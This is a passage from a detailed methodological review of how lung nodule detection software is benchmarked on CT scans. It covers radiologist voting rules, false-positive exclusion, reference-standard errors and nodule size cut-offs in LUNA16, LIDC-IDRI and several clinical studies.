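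The studies also used different scans. LUNA16's scans average 2.6 nodules each if one vote is enough. Choi and Choi's averaged the same, but two other studies that accepted one vote and used the 3 mm limit averaged only 1.7 or 1.8, so they may have started with different kinds of patients. Other studies set different size limits, including a one-vote study that counted only nodules from 5 to 20 mm. Several studies also had so few nodules that detecting or missing a few could noticeably change the sensitivity. In one study with 68 nodules, each nodule accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of sensitivity.

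Slice thickness probably matters less. The slices were 3 mm thick or less wherever the table gives their thickness, and Soliman's network lost only 2.4 points on unanimous nodules when slice thickness rose from 1 mm to 3 mm. At 5 mm it lost 13.2 points, twice the effect of changing from four votes to three. Including scans with slices that thick would make a comparison even harder to interpret.

Finally, Setio and colleagues point out that developers had used LIDC-IDRI scans to refine earlier systems, which tends to raise scores on those scans. The amount of tuning would have varied between teams. To isolate the effect of the voting rule, researchers have to score the same marks on the same scans under each rule, as Soliman did for two of the rules.

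### The case for a strict rule

Counting only the nodules that all four radiologists marked gives clear targets, because a developer can hardly argue that the software was right to ignore one of them. Jacobs and colleagues gave a similar reason for measuring sensitivity only on unanimous nodules, which they regarded as having the "highest level of evidence". They had screening in mind, where a system should find every nodule that could be cancer, but too many false alarms add to radiologists' work and can lead to unnecessary follow-up.

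Some unanimous nodules are also hard to detect. Herakles missed 141 of them, including 52 larger than 8 mm. On the longer list of 2,290 nodules, Herakles would have 973 misses, nearly half of them nodules that only one radiologist had marked. A developer who saw only the overall sensitivity of 57.5% could not tell how many of the misses were serious.

A reference list that includes nodules marked by only one radiologist also penalises a system for rejecting lesions that most radiologists rejected. For about half of the LIDC's single-vote nodules of any size, at least one other reader had marked the same lesion as a non-nodule. Software that agreed with that other reader would have a lower measured sensitivity.

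A one-vote rule can also give one generous reader a lot of influence. Jacobs and colleagues asked four chest radiologists to classify 269 spots that the Herakles software had already marked but no LIDC reader had. One radiologist called 153 of them nodules of at least 3 mm, while the others accepted 119, 97 and 84. A one-vote rule would count the 177 spots that at least one radiologist accepted, and the most generous reader accepted 86% of those.

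The unanimous rule has the opposite weakness, because any one reader can exclude a nodule by not accepting it. Only 45 of the 269 spots were accepted by all four readers, and the total could not have exceeded the 84 that the strictest reader accepted. A majority rule depends less on the strictest and most lenient readers.

### The case for a loose rule

The main objection to strict rules is that they may leave out early cancers. A cancer can be small or faint when it first appears on a scan, and some radiologists on a panel may overlook it.

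Non-solid and part-solid nodules are the greatest concern. Setio and colleagues describe them as less common than solid nodules but more likely to be cancerous. Of the 141 unanimous nodules that Herakles missed, 42 were of these types. Five of the seven complete systems in LUNA16 scored below 0.3 on non-solid nodules. Non-solid nodules made up only 5% of the list, so improving on them would do little for a developer's ranking. If faint nodules get fewer votes than solid ones, a rule that requires more readers to agree weakens that incentive further.

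Some faint nodules get no votes. Setio and colleagues took marks from their combined system that had counted as false positives, removed the obvious errors, and gave the remaining 127 to four expert readers. At least three of the four accepted 69 of these marks as nodules of 3 mm or more. The LIDC's readers had mostly overlooked these nodules because they were small or hard to see. If four radiologists can all miss such a nodule, one or two votes may sometimes mean that the others did not notice it. A looser rule would recover the nodules that only one reader noticed, but not those that everyone missed.

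Nobody knows how many cancers a strict rule excludes. LUNA16 has diagnostic cancer labels for only 67 lesions, too few to show whether cancer is common among nodules with one or two votes. The argument for a loose rule therefore relies on the general risk that early cancers are inconspicuous, and nobody has shown that LUNA16's disputed nodules include many early cancers.

Researchers can also limit the drawbacks of requiring few votes by being stricter about which nodules count. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* accepted a nodule on one reader's vote, but only if it required follow-up. The nodule had to be at least 6 mm across unless the patient had a history of cancer or a lesion that strongly suggested cancer.

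A paper can let readers calculate sensitivity at all four thresholds by reporting the detection rate for nodules with exactly one, two, three and four votes, along with the number of nodules in each group. For Herakles, the detection rates in these groups are 32%, 50%, 62% and 82%. Readers cannot calculate false positives per scan from the same figures, because they also depend on how the test treats a mark on a nodule with too few votes.

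## What counts as a false positive

A CAD system often marks a lesion that only one or two of the four radiologists called a nodule. Under a three-vote rule that mark is not a hit, but benchmark organisers can either count it as an error or ignore it. For one system tested on LIDC-IDRI scans, this choice changed the false positive rate by a factor of about three. The rate also depends on how many nodules the panel overlooked, because a correct mark on an overlooked nodule counts as a false positive.

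### How benchmarks came to ignore some marks

The practice of ignoring marks on doubtful lesions goes back to ANODE09. In *Comparing and combining algorithms for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules*, van Ginneken, Armato and colleagues (2009) describe its 50 test scans, which came from the NELSON lung cancer screening trial. A very experienced reader and a radiologist in training annotated the scans separately, and a third radiologist settled their disagreements. They recorded 207 "relevant" findings, which a CAD system should detect, and 433 "irrelevant" ones of three kinds:

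- look-alikes, such as scars, that an expert did not believe to be nodules
- nodules with benign features, such as calcification
- nodules less than 4 mm across.

The organisers also moved some ordinary nodules into the irrelevant group when a scan contained many of them, so that a few patients would not dominate the score.

The scoring program discarded marks on irrelevant findings, as LUNA16's later did. Scans had an average of 8.7 irrelevant findings each, while the seven-point score only goes up to eight false positives per scan. Without this rule, a system that marked every irrelevant finding would have exceeded that limit even if it made no other errors.

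The organisers mainly argued that it would be unfair to count certain marks as false positives. Small nodules are so hard to measure that a mark on one just under 4 mm should not count as an error. Some radiologists would welcome a mark on a calcified nodule. Scars are hard to tell from nodules that may be cancer, so a mark on a scar is less wrong than one on a branching blood vessel.

LUNA16 adopted the rule. Its excluded findings are the 1,104 nodules with one or two votes, 11,509 marks for nodules under 3 mm and 19,004 marks for non-nodules. The last two figures count individual readers' marks, so a lesion marked by all four readers is counted four times. The 30,513 marks must therefore cover at least 7,600 places, or about nine per scan. Setio and colleagues argue that these lesions are real abnormalities that could matter for another diagnosis, and that a mark on one is therefore "not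 a true false positive mark".

LUNA16 entrants can also see which locations carry no penalty, since its data page says the list of excluded findings comes with the evaluation script. ANODE09 published such labels only for its five example scans and kept those for the test scans secret, partly to stop researchers from devising their own ways of scoring.

### Gaps in the exclusion list

The rule applies to a mark only if a reader recorded the lesion. The LIDC's record of non-nodules is incomplete, so LUNA16 may ignore a mark on one scar and count a mark on a similar scar as an error. The same thing happened in ANODE09. When van Ginneken and colleagues looked at the 100 most suspicious false positives of a combined system, branching vessels were the most common, but some were small scars. In one example, the annotators had left a scar at the top of the lung off their list because it did not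 look much like a nodule, although they had listed many other scars there.

A CAD mark near an excluded lesion can still count as a false positive if it falls outside the matching distance. Setio and colleagues found such marks near lesions that LIDC readers had annotated. Most of those lesions were not round, and a sphere around the centre fits a long scar poorly.

Exclusion lists also differ from test to test. *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system*, a study of a commercial program on routine scans from Edinburgh, ignored marks on nodules under 3 mm, on masses over 30 mm and on nodules that only one reader had found, but it counted marks on scars. The readers classed 1,088 of the program's marks as non-nodules. Of these, 283 were on collapsed lung tissue, 229 on scars and 157 on fibrosis, which together make up 61%, and only 126 were on blood vessels. LIDC readers could have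 recorded many of the collapsed, scarred or fibrotic areas as non-nodules, and LUNA16 ignores marks on those. The same marks would therefore give a higher false positive rate under the Edinburgh rules than under LUNA16's, even though both tests exclude disputed findings.

Other researchers have dropped the middle category. *Deep Learning on Point Clouds for False Positive Reduction at Nodule Detection* (2020) used LUNA16's 888 scans but required the software to find every nodule that at least one radiologist had marked, and counted nodules of 3 mm or less as false positives. The researchers wanted a system that would find as many nodules as possible, including controversial ones. They report that the longer list of required nodules generally lowered sensitivity at low false positive rates.

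### One system at 3.1 or 1.0 false positives per scan

Jacobs and colleagues measured the effect of exclusion on Herakles, the commercial prototype whose detection rate was lower for nodules with fewer votes. They counted only unanimous nodules as hits and every other detection as a false positive. At its normal threshold, Herakles found 82% of the unanimous nodules and produced 2,720 false positives, or 3.1 per scan. More than half of these were on lesions that at least one LIDC reader had marked.

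| What the mark was on | Marks | Per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule of at least 3 mm, three votes | 254 | 0.29 |
| Nodule of at least 3 mm, two votes | 208 | 0.23 |
| Nodule of at least 3 mm, one vote | 219 | 0.25 |
| Nodule under 3 mm | 423 | 0.48 |
| Non-nodule | 508 | 0.57 |
| Nothing that an LIDC reader had marked | 1,108 | 1.25 |
| Total | 2,720 | 3.06 |

Ignoring marks on disputed lesions and adding 45 nodules that the LIDC readers had missed gave Herakles a sensitivity of 83% at 1.0 false positives per scan. The whole one-point rise in sensitivity came from the added nodules. Herakles had found all 45, which raised its total from 636 of 777 nodules to 681 of 822. When the 45 nodules were added but marks on disputed lesions still counted as errors, its sensitivity was 83% at 3.0 false positives per scan.

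The counts in the table do not exactly give 1.0 false positives per scan. Subtracting the 45 new nodules from the 1,108 unmatched marks leaves 1,063, or 1.2 per scan. The rest of the reduction may come from excluding every unmatched mark that at least one of the four reviewing radiologists called a nodule of some size. There were 250 such marks, and subtracting them from the 1,108 would leave 858 false positives, or 0.97 per scan.

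The same counts give the false positive rate that goes with Herakles's sensitivity under each voting rule, again assuming at most one mark per disputed nodule.

| Votes required | Sensitivity | False positives per scan if all other marks count | False positives per scan if marks on any LIDC lesion are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 81.9% | 3.06 | 1.25 |
| At least three | 75.0% | 2.78 | 1.25 |
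| At least two | 68.5% | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| At least one | 57.5% | 2.30 | 1.25 |

If every mark that isn't a hit counts as an error, loosening the voting rule lowers the false positive rate, because marks on disputed nodules become hits. With exclusion, the rate stays at 1.25, because a mark on a disputed nodule is either a hit or ignored. The organisers' choice of voting rule then affects only sensitivity rather than both axes of the FROC curve, which is an advantage for a benchmark.

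Excluding marks on disputed lesions from the false positives does not change sensitivity at a fixed threshold, but it raises a score like LUNA16's, which is based on sensitivity at fixed false positive rates. Suppose a system running on 100 scans finds 75% of the nodules, with 60 marks on disputed lesions and 40 other wrong marks. At a lower threshold it finds 85%, with 110 marks on disputed lesions and 100 other wrong marks. If every wrong mark counts, the system reaches one false positive per scan at the higher threshold, where its sensitivity is 75%. If marks on disputed lesions are excluded, it reaches that rate at the lower threshold, where its sensitivity is 85%.

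Excluding irrelevant findings from the false positives helps some systems more than others. Van Ginneken and colleagues rescored the six ANODE09 systems as if the irrelevant findings were the targets. Some systems detected quite a few, mostly tiny nodules, and others did not. Exclusion helps a program that marks every small nodule much more than one built to discard anything under 4 mm, so it can change their ranking. All six systems were still better at detecting relevant findings than irrelevant ones at one false positive per scan.

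### Which rate suits which purpose

A radiologist who uses the software has to look at every mark, including those that a benchmark ignores. Herakles made 3,356 marks in total, or 3.8 per scan. Someone who knew only that it had "1.0 false positives per scan" and that the scans averaged about one unanimous nodule each would expect roughly half as many marks.

Too many marks may also make radiologists less careful. In the Edinburgh study, the researchers set the program to a low threshold, which produced about seven false positives per scan. One reader dismissed 36 marks that most of the panel accepted as nodules. *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system* suggests that readers who see so many marks may get used to rejecting them, although the readers may simply have disagreed about what a nodule is.

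Exclusion is therefore the better rule for comparing detection methods. Researchers want to know whether a method confuses nodules with normal anatomy, and penalizing it for marking a nodule that two of four radiologists accepted does little to measure that. For a hospital that wants to estimate the extra work, the total number of marks per scan is a simpler measure than the stricter count of false positives, and it does not depend on the panel. The stricter count would also include more than wasted time, since Herakles's 254 marks on nodules that three of four radiologists had accepted would be part of it.

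A paper can serve both purposes by publishing a table like the Herakles breakdown. Readers can then calculate the false positive rate with or without small nodules, non-nodules, or nodules with a given number of votes.

### Nodules that the panel missed

Exclusion cannot help when no reader marked the lesion. In an interview for AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD systems compared*, Colin Jacobs pointed out that if the readers missed a nodule, a CAD mark there is "wrongly classified as false positive". His team therefore had four radiologists review Herakles's unmatched marks, after a researcher removed obvious errors such as branching vessels and thickened fissures. All four accepted 45 of the marks as nodules of at least 3 mm.

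These 45 nodules were mostly small and faint. Thirty-six were under 6 mm, and the radiologist who described them gave 32 a low score for conspicuity. Eighteen touched a vessel, the pleura or a fissure. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the LIDC readers missed such nodules partly because they viewed only axial slices. Ten of the 45 were calcified and so would not have mattered to a patient.

The new radiologists also had an easier task than the LIDC readers, because the software had already marked each spot. The 45 nodules are good evidence that the LIDC list is incomplete, but weaker evidence that Herakles detects nodules better than a radiologist, because nobody measured how many the radiologists would have found with the same help.

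LUNA16's organisers ran a similar review with stronger software, which they made by combining several entries. They set the threshold at 0.25 false positives per scan, which gives 222 false positives over 888 scans. Only 127 of these went to the four readers, because researchers had also removed marks that narrowly missed an LIDC lesion. The organisers reused the earlier opinions on any mark that Herakles had also made, so the nodules from the two reviews overlap and their counts cannot be added together.

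Setio and colleagues report how many of the 222 marks were accepted as nodules of 3 mm or more by at least one, two, three or four readers. Subtracting each number from 222 gives the corrected number of false positives, which can be used to calculate a corrected false positive rate.

| Readers who must accept the mark | Accepted as nodules | False positives left | Per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 222 | 0.25 |
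| All four | 41 | 181 | 0.20 |
| At least three | 69 | 153 | 0.17 |
| At least two | 91 | 131 | 0.15 |
| At least one | 108 | 114 | 0.13 |

Under LUNA16's own three-vote rule, 69 of the 222 false positives were nodules, and reclassifying them lowers the false-positive rate by almost a third, to about 0.17 per scan. If one reader's vote is enough, nearly half of the 222 count as nodules. Sensitivity changes much less. A system that had found 90% of the 1,186 listed nodules would have found 1,136 of 1,255 after the 69 were added, or 90.5%.

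Nodules that the panel missed seem to be concentrated among the marks that the software scores highest. All four readers accepted 41 of the 222 marks in LUNA16's review (18%), but only 45 of Herakles's 1,108 unmatched marks (4%). Herakles ran at a much lower threshold, so its marks included many more doubtful spots. It was also an older and weaker system, which probably explains part of the difference.

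For this reason, errors in the reference standard distort the FROC curve most at its left end. A system that correctly assigned very high confidence to all 69 missed nodules would use up 62% of the 111 false positives allowed at the lowest false-positive rate included in the score. A system that rejected those nodules would still have all 111 available for its real mistakes.

The organisers published the additional nodules for developers to use, but the reference standard still lacked some real nodules at the time of LUNA16's September 2017 announcement, so leaderboard scores contained the original errors.

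### Why reviewing only the software's marks flatters it

Both reviews started from the software's false positives, so they could only improve its results. Suppose a panel lists *n* nodules and the software finds *h* of them. Reviewers then accept *m* of its false positives as nodules. The software found every one of these by definition, so its sensitivity goes from *h*/*n* to:

(*h* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

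This is higher than *h*/*n* unless the software had already found everything. But there may be another *u* nodules that the panel and the software both missed, and a review of the software's marks will never reveal them. Including those, sensitivity would be:

(*h* + *m*) / (*n* + *m* + *u*)

For Herakles, *h* is 636, *n* is 777 and *m* is 45, so the review raises sensitivity from 81.9% to 82.8%. Ten nodules missed by both the LIDC readers and Herakles would cancel the gain. If Herakles had found only half of the nodules that the LIDC readers overlooked, *u* would be 45 and its sensitivity would be 78.5%, lower than before the review. The true share may be lower than half, since Herakles found only 32% of the nodules with a single LIDC vote.

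The false positive rate is also biased, because new readers reviewed only the marks that had counted as errors, not those that had counted as hits. They would presumably have rejected some of the LIDC's nodules too, particularly under a three-vote rule, and the software's marks on those nodules would no longer have counted as hits. A fair review would mix both kinds of marks without telling readers which was which.

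Reviewing only one system's marks can also distort a comparison between systems. Jacobs and colleagues tested three systems, but only the best one, Herakles, had its marks reviewed and its results corrected. If they had used the longer list for all three, the other two would have been penalized for missing any of the 45 added nodules, while nodules that only they had found would still have counted as false positives. The same problem can arise later when developers download the extra nodules as an improved reference standard, because new software that resembles Herakles will tend to find the same nodules.

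The remedy is to pool the marks of every reader and system before the review and have the reviewers search the scans as well, as Rubin and colleagues did in 2005. In *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* (Zhao, de Bock and colleagues, 2012), two expert radiologists reviewed the findings of a CAD system and two human readers but did not look for additional nodules. This is reasonably fair to both the system and the readers, but it overstates the sensitivity of both because nodules that neither found are not counted.

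### When the panel sees the software's marks

Software can influence the reference standard more directly if the panel sees its marks while reading. In the Edinburgh study, two radiologists each read half of the scans with the program's marks and half without, so every scan had one reading of each kind. A third radiologist, who did not see the marks, settled disagreements. The resulting list was the standard for scoring both the program and the two radiologists.

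An invented example shows how this can raise the software's score. Suppose there are 100 faint nodules and the software marks 50 of them. A radiologist working alone marks each nodule with probability 0.45, but a radiologist who sees a software mark on it accepts it with probability 0.8. The third radiologist accepts 80% of the disputed nodules. A nodule with a software mark then has a 78% chance of joining the list:

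0.8 × 0.45 + (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45) × 0.8 = 0.78

The same calculation gives 60% for a nodule that the software had not marked. The list would contain about 39 nodules that the software had marked and 30 that it had not, so the software's measured sensitivity would be 57% when it had found 50% of the nodules.

The Edinburgh radiologists found more nodules with the program than without it (80.3% sensitivity versus 71.9%), although the list used to calculate those percentages included their own readings. The 36 nodules that one reader dismissed show that seeing a mark can also lead a reader to dismiss a nodule. The two effects can't be separated in this study because no panel read all the scans without the software.

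### Two commercial systems and two radiologists in 2026

A more recent study gave its evaluators the marks made by every radiologist and program it tested. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) compared two radiologists with two commercial programs on chest CT scans from 102 patients at the University of Yamanashi in Japan. The patients had confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including cancer that had spread from elsewhere. The slices were 5 mm thick, as in the hospital's routine practice. Reader A had 19 years of experience in thoracic radiology and Reader B had five. AI 1 was made by Fujifilm and AI 2 by Plusman.

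Two other radiologists drew up the reference standard. One made an initial evaluation of the scans. The other then reviewed that evaluation using the clinical and pathology reports and the marks of both readers and both programs, and the two discussed any differences until they agreed. Their list had 353 nodules and masses. It included solid lesions of at least 3 mm and ground-glass lesions of at least 5 mm. The researchers took these limits from AI 1's specifications.

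| | Sensitivity | False positives per scan | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Reader B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| AI 1 | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| AI 2 | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

Both programs made significantly more false positives than either radiologist. Reader B made more than twice as many as Reader A, though both radiologists had the same instructions. Reader B also found significantly more nodules than Reader A or either program. The sensitivities of Reader A and AI 1 differed by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

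The programs and the radiologists tended to miss different kinds of nodules. Reader A had most trouble with ground-glass nodules and with nodules beside vessels or consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). AI 1 was weaker in the central part of the lungs. AI 2 missed more masses 30 mm or larger, and did worse in the six patients with at least ten nodules each, who together had 138 of the 353 nodules. Thick slices probably put both programs at a disadvantage, because developers usually train such software on thin ones.

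This design avoids the bias of reviewing only one side's marks. A nodule could join the list even if only one program or only Reader A had found it. Nodules that all four had missed also had some chance of inclusion through the first evaluator's own reading. Rubin's panel did not know who had made each mark, but Watanabe and colleagues do not say that this was true of their evaluators. Radiologists may trust a colleague's mark more than a program's, and they may share the readers' idea of what a nodule looks like. Either tendency would lower the readers' false positive rates relative to the programs'.

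The evaluators removed 13 pleural nodules from the analysis but had no general category of ignored lesions. This affected AI 2 most, because it marks nodules as small as 2 mm and the list began at 3 mm or 5 mm. When it correctly marked a nodule below the limit, the mark counted as a false positive. LUNA16 would have ignored such a mark if a reader had recorded the nodule. The Yamanashi list required the software to find masses, whereas the Edinburgh study ignored marks on them.

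Watanabe's paper does not give the number of AI 2's false positives that were real nodules below the size limit. Its published rates imply about 813 false positives for AI 2 and about 539 for AI 1. If 274 of AI 2's were small real nodules, the two programs would have had the same rate, so their ranking on false positives is uncertain. For AI 2 to match Reader B, about 450 of its false positives (55%) would have to be such nodules. AI 1 used the same size limits as the list, so this problem cannot explain why it made more false positives than the radiologists.

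## Size cut-offs

Size limits affect tests other than the one at Yamanashi, because most nodules in a typical test set are only a few millimetres above the lower limit. Whether one of these nodules counts can depend on who measures it and how.

### Where the limits come from

The lower limit of 3 mm in LIDC-IDRI was a practical compromise, and the upper limit of 30 mm follows the definition of a nodule. Clinical guidelines use larger thresholds than 3 mm because they are used to decide who needs another scan. In the United States, radiologists report screening scans with Lung-RADS, a set of categories from the American College of Radiology (ACR). The thresholds in ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022) are still current. *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) calls it the latest version, and the clinical review *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026) relies on it. The table gives the main limits for solid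 nodules, with the volume of a sphere of each diameter.

| Diameter | Volume | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 14 mm³ | Lower limit in LIDC-IDRI and LUNA16 |
| 4 mm | 34 mm³ | Lung-RADS: a nodule that has appeared since the last scan needs another CT in six months |
| 4.6 mm | 50 mm³ | NELSON screening trial: smallest nodule that needs follow-up |
| 6 mm | 113 mm³ | Lung-RADS: a nodule on the first scan needs another CT in six months |
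| 8 mm | 268 mm³ | Lung-RADS: another CT in three months |
| 15 mm | 1,767 mm³ | Lung-RADS: referral for further clinical evaluation |
| 30 mm | 14,137 mm³ | Upper limit for a nodule |

For nodules found by chance outside screening, the Fleischner Society (2017) also uses limits of 6 and 8 mm, but equates them to volumes of 100 and 250 mm³. A solid nodule of 105 mm³ is therefore below the 6 mm limit in Lung-RADS but above it in the Fleischner guidelines. The limits also depend on the type of nodule. For a ground-glass nodule on a first scan, Lung-RADS recommends an early repeat scan only if the nodule measures at least 30 mm.

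Higher clinical size limits avoid many unnecessary scans but delay some diagnoses. The National Lung Screening Trial counted a scan as positive if it showed a nodule of at least 4 mm. According to *Projected outcomes using different nodule sizes*, the largest nodule measured 7 mm or less in 64% of the positive scans. A limit of 5 mm would have avoided 16% of false positives (positive scans in people without cancer) but missed or delayed 1% of cancer diagnoses. According to CTSNet's *Projected Outcomes Using Different Nodule Sizes*, a limit of 8 mm would have avoided 66% of false positives but missed or delayed 11% of cancer diagnoses.

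### From diameter to volume

A sphere of diameter *d* has the volume:

*V* = π*d*³ / 6

Because volume depends on the cube of the diameter, a small percentage error in diameter becomes about three times as large in volume. If a reader measures a 10 mm nodule as 10.5 mm, the volume is 16% too high. The same half-millimetre error on a 3 mm nodule raises the volume by 59%, from 14 to 22 mm³.

The conversion works for sizes but not for changes in size. Lung-RADS defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm in mean diameter and gives "> 2 mm³" as the equivalent, which is the volume of a sphere 1.5 mm across. A nodule that grows from 6 to 7.5 mm gains 108 mm³.

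### Different ways to measure one lesion

Radiologists can measure a nodule's longest axis on one slice, average its long and short axes, or outline it on every slice and add up the volume. All three methods give the same size for a perfect sphere. Suppose a nodule measures 7 by 4.6 mm on a horizontal slice and extends 9 mm from top to bottom. Its longest axis on the slice is over a 6 mm limit, but its mean diameter is 5.8 mm, which is under. Its volume is about 152 mm³, equal to that of a sphere 6.6 mm in diameter, which is also over the limit. Lung-RADS uses the mean diameter but lets the radiologist measure in any plane. The mean would be 8.0 mm on a vertical plane through the two longer axes, enough for a repeat scan in three months.

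In an LIDC study, Reeves, Biancardi and colleagues (2007) compared methods of measuring size on 518 nodules that at least one radiologist had outlined. They converted every result to an equivalent diameter and counted the nodules larger than 6 mm. There were 228 such nodules when measured by volume and 310 when measured by longest axis. Two formulas that combine length and width on a single slice gave 197 and 242. One flat, elongated lesion measured 21.7 mm along its longest axis but 10.6 mm by volume.

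Reeves and colleagues then imagined a CAD system that marks every nodule larger than 6 mm by volume and nothing else. If the reference list used the longest axis, the system would find 223 of 310 nodules, a sensitivity of 72%. Against the list of 197, it would find 183, or 93% (the paper gives 95%), and its other 45 marks would be false positives. That is 0.17 false positives per scan over the 265 scans, which is above the lowest rate used in LUNA16's score. The consortium planned to publish one size for each nodule so that researchers who chose the same cut-off would get the same list.

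Whether a nodule met the 3 mm limit depended on the readers' estimates of its size. The smallest of the 518 nodules had a volume-based diameter of 2.03 mm, although at least one radiologist had judged it to be over 3 mm. Reeves and colleagues excluded four lesions that readers had outlined, with volume-based diameters between 33 and 68 mm.

### How much outlines vary

Even with one method of measurement, the result depends on where the reader draws the edge. In *Evaluation of Lung MDCT Nodule Annotation Across Radiologists and Methods* (2006), Meyer, Johnson and colleagues had six radiologists outline 23 nodules with three drawing programs, which gave 18 outlines per nodule. The radiologists drew entirely by hand in one program, while the other two generated an outline based on brightness that the radiologists could edit. The radiologists knew where each nodule was, so the experiment measured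 only disagreement about edges.

Differences between radiologists accounted for 40% of the variance in volume, and differences between programs for 31%. The standard deviation was about 20% of a nodule's volume, which corresponds to 6–7% of its diameter, or 0.2 mm for a 3 mm nodule.

That may be too low for small nodules. Meyer's statistical model uses proportional differences, so large nodules do not dominate it. Its coefficients imply that the combination of radiologist and program with the largest volumes produced almost four times the volume of the combination with the smallest, a ratio of about 1.6 in diameter.

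Meyer and colleagues also compared the positions of the outlines, using a map of how many outlines enclosed each point. Differences between radiologists explained 15% of the variance in this measure and differences between programs explained 3.5%, while 60% was random. Comparing only volumes misses some of this variation, because an outline that is too wide on one side and too narrow on the other can still enclose about the right amount of tissue.

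In Reeves's study, 127 nodules had outlines from all four readers. For a 10 mm nodule, the standard deviation between readers was 0.85 mm for diameters calculated from volume and 1.16 mm for the longest axis. Across nearly all sizes, the standard deviation for volume-based diameters was between 0.49 and 1.25 mm, and it was lower for smaller nodules.

### Nodules close to 3 mm

A standard deviation of 0.5 mm is therefore a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, assumption for the smallest nodules. Suppose that all four readers see a nodule 3.2 mm across, and that their measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The nodule is 0.4 standard deviations above the limit, so each reader has a probability *p* of 0.655 of measuring it at 3 mm or more. The chance that at least three of the four do so is:

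4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.57

The same calculation gives 12% for a nodule of 2.8 mm. The table extends it to other sizes and voting rules.

| True diameter | One given reader measures 3 mm or more | At least one of four | At least three of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm | 16% | 50% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 2.8 mm | 34% | 82% | 12% | 1% |
| 3.0 mm | 50% | 94% | 31% | 6% |
| 3.2 mm | 66% | 99% | 57% | 18% |
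| 3.5 mm | 84% | Over 99% | 88% | 50% |
| 4.0 mm | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 91% |

The voting rule thus also changes the effective size limit, which can differ by a millimetre between two benchmarks with the same stated limit of 3 mm. A nodule has an even chance of being included at 2.5 mm if one vote is enough, at about 3.15 mm under LUNA16's rule, and at 3.5 mm if all four radiologists must agree.

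Two panels with identical habits would also disagree often, even if neither doubted that a spot was a nodule. Each would list a 3.2 mm nodule 57% of the time, so they would make the same decision about it in only 51% of cases.

Real readers' errors probably have a standard deviation larger than 0.5 mm. At 0.5 mm, all 16 of Gierada's readers would usually have agreed that a nodule reached 4 mm once it measured 5 mm, but they agreed unanimously only at about 6 mm. Readers' errors are also probably not fully independent, since a blurred edge may lead several readers to draw too wide an outline. LIDC readers could also see one another's marks before choosing a size category. Shared errors would make the votes less evenly split without making them more accurate.

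### Why a higher cut-off usually raises sensitivity

Raising the minimum size removes the smallest nodules from the list. If the software finds a smaller share of those nodules than of the rest, its sensitivity rises, as it can when a benchmark requires more votes.

In *Effect of CAD on Radiologists' Detection of Lung Nodules on Thoracic CT*, Sahiner, Chan and colleagues (2009) had six radiologists read 85 scans, 52 of them from the LIDC, first without CAD and then with it. A separate expert panel had listed 241 nodules in the scans, with a mean diameter of 5.3 mm.

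| Smallest nodule counted | CAD alone | Radiologists without CAD | Radiologists with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 54% | 55.9% | 66.5% |
| 4 mm | 64% | 67.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 mm | 68% | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| 6 mm | 76% | 83.6% | 90.1% |

Raising the size cut-off from 3 to 6 mm increased the software's sensitivity by 22 percentage points, with 5.6 false positives per scan at both cut-offs. The radiologists' sensitivity rose even more, so their lead over the software grew from about two percentage points to nearly eight. They also made far fewer false positives, 0.67 per scan without CAD and 0.78 with it.

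The size limit also affected the study's main conclusion. Sahiner and colleagues judged the benefit of CAD with a figure of merit that accounts for false positives. CAD improved it significantly with a minimum nodule size of 3 or 4 mm, but not with a minimum of 5 or 6 mm. Sensitivity improved significantly at all four limits. A higher limit leaves fewer nodules, which makes a real benefit harder to detect, so the lack of a significant improvement at 5 mm is only weak evidence that CAD does not help with larger nodules.

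Raising the size cut-off does not always raise sensitivity. An earlier conference report on the study, by Sahiner, Chan and colleagues (2007), also used 85 scans but had a reference list of only 122 nodules. The software's sensitivity was 77% for nodules over 3 mm and 79% for those over 6 mm. It had found 20 of the 27 nodules between 3 and 4 mm, or 74%, so leaving them out made almost no difference. The longer 2009 list probably included more small nodules that were hard to see. The lists may differ in other ways too, since the largest lesion measured 88.8 mm on the 2007 list and 18.6 mm on the 2009 list.

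Nodule size had a modest effect on detection by a newer program, qCT. Paramasamy, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tested it on scans from a Dutch university hospital in *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization*. Three radiologists contributed to a reference list of 183 nodules, of which qCT found 149 (81.4%). The table groups the nodules by mean diameter and then by volume, using the Fleischner limits.

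| Size group | Nodules by diameter | Share found | Nodules by volume | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm, or under 100 mm³ | 99 | 79% | 45 | 73% |
| 6–8 mm, or 100–250 mm³ | 37 | 78% | 46 | 76% |
| Over 8 mm, or over 250 mm³ | 47 | 89% | 92 | 88% |

Excluding nodules under 6 mm would raise sensitivity only from 81.4% to 84.5%, and chance could account for the difference between the smallest and largest groups. Density seems to have mattered more, since ground-glass nodules made up half of the 34 misses. Group sizes depended heavily on whether nodules were measured by diameter or volume. More than half were under 6 mm in diameter, but only a quarter were under 100 mm³.

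### What happens to marks below the limit

When a size cut-off excludes a nodule, the organisers must decide how to score a mark on it. In Paramasamy's study, the program made 49 false positives on the 121 scans with nodules, or 0.40 per scan. A 6 mm cut-off would exclude 78 nodules that the program had found. The rate would rise to 1.05 per scan if marks on these nodules counted as false positives, but would stay at 0.40 if the test ignored them, as LUNA16 does with excluded findings.

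Zhao and colleagues reported results both ways. They drew 400 scans at random from the first round of the NELSON trial and ran a Siemens program designed for solid nodules over 3 mm. Two readers had also examined each scan, and the researchers pooled the readers' findings. The readers or the program marked 1,667 findings, and an expert panel decided that 151 of them needed follow-up. Nearly all of these 151 were solid nodules of at least 50 mm³. About 820 of the other findings were nodules smaller than 50 mm³.

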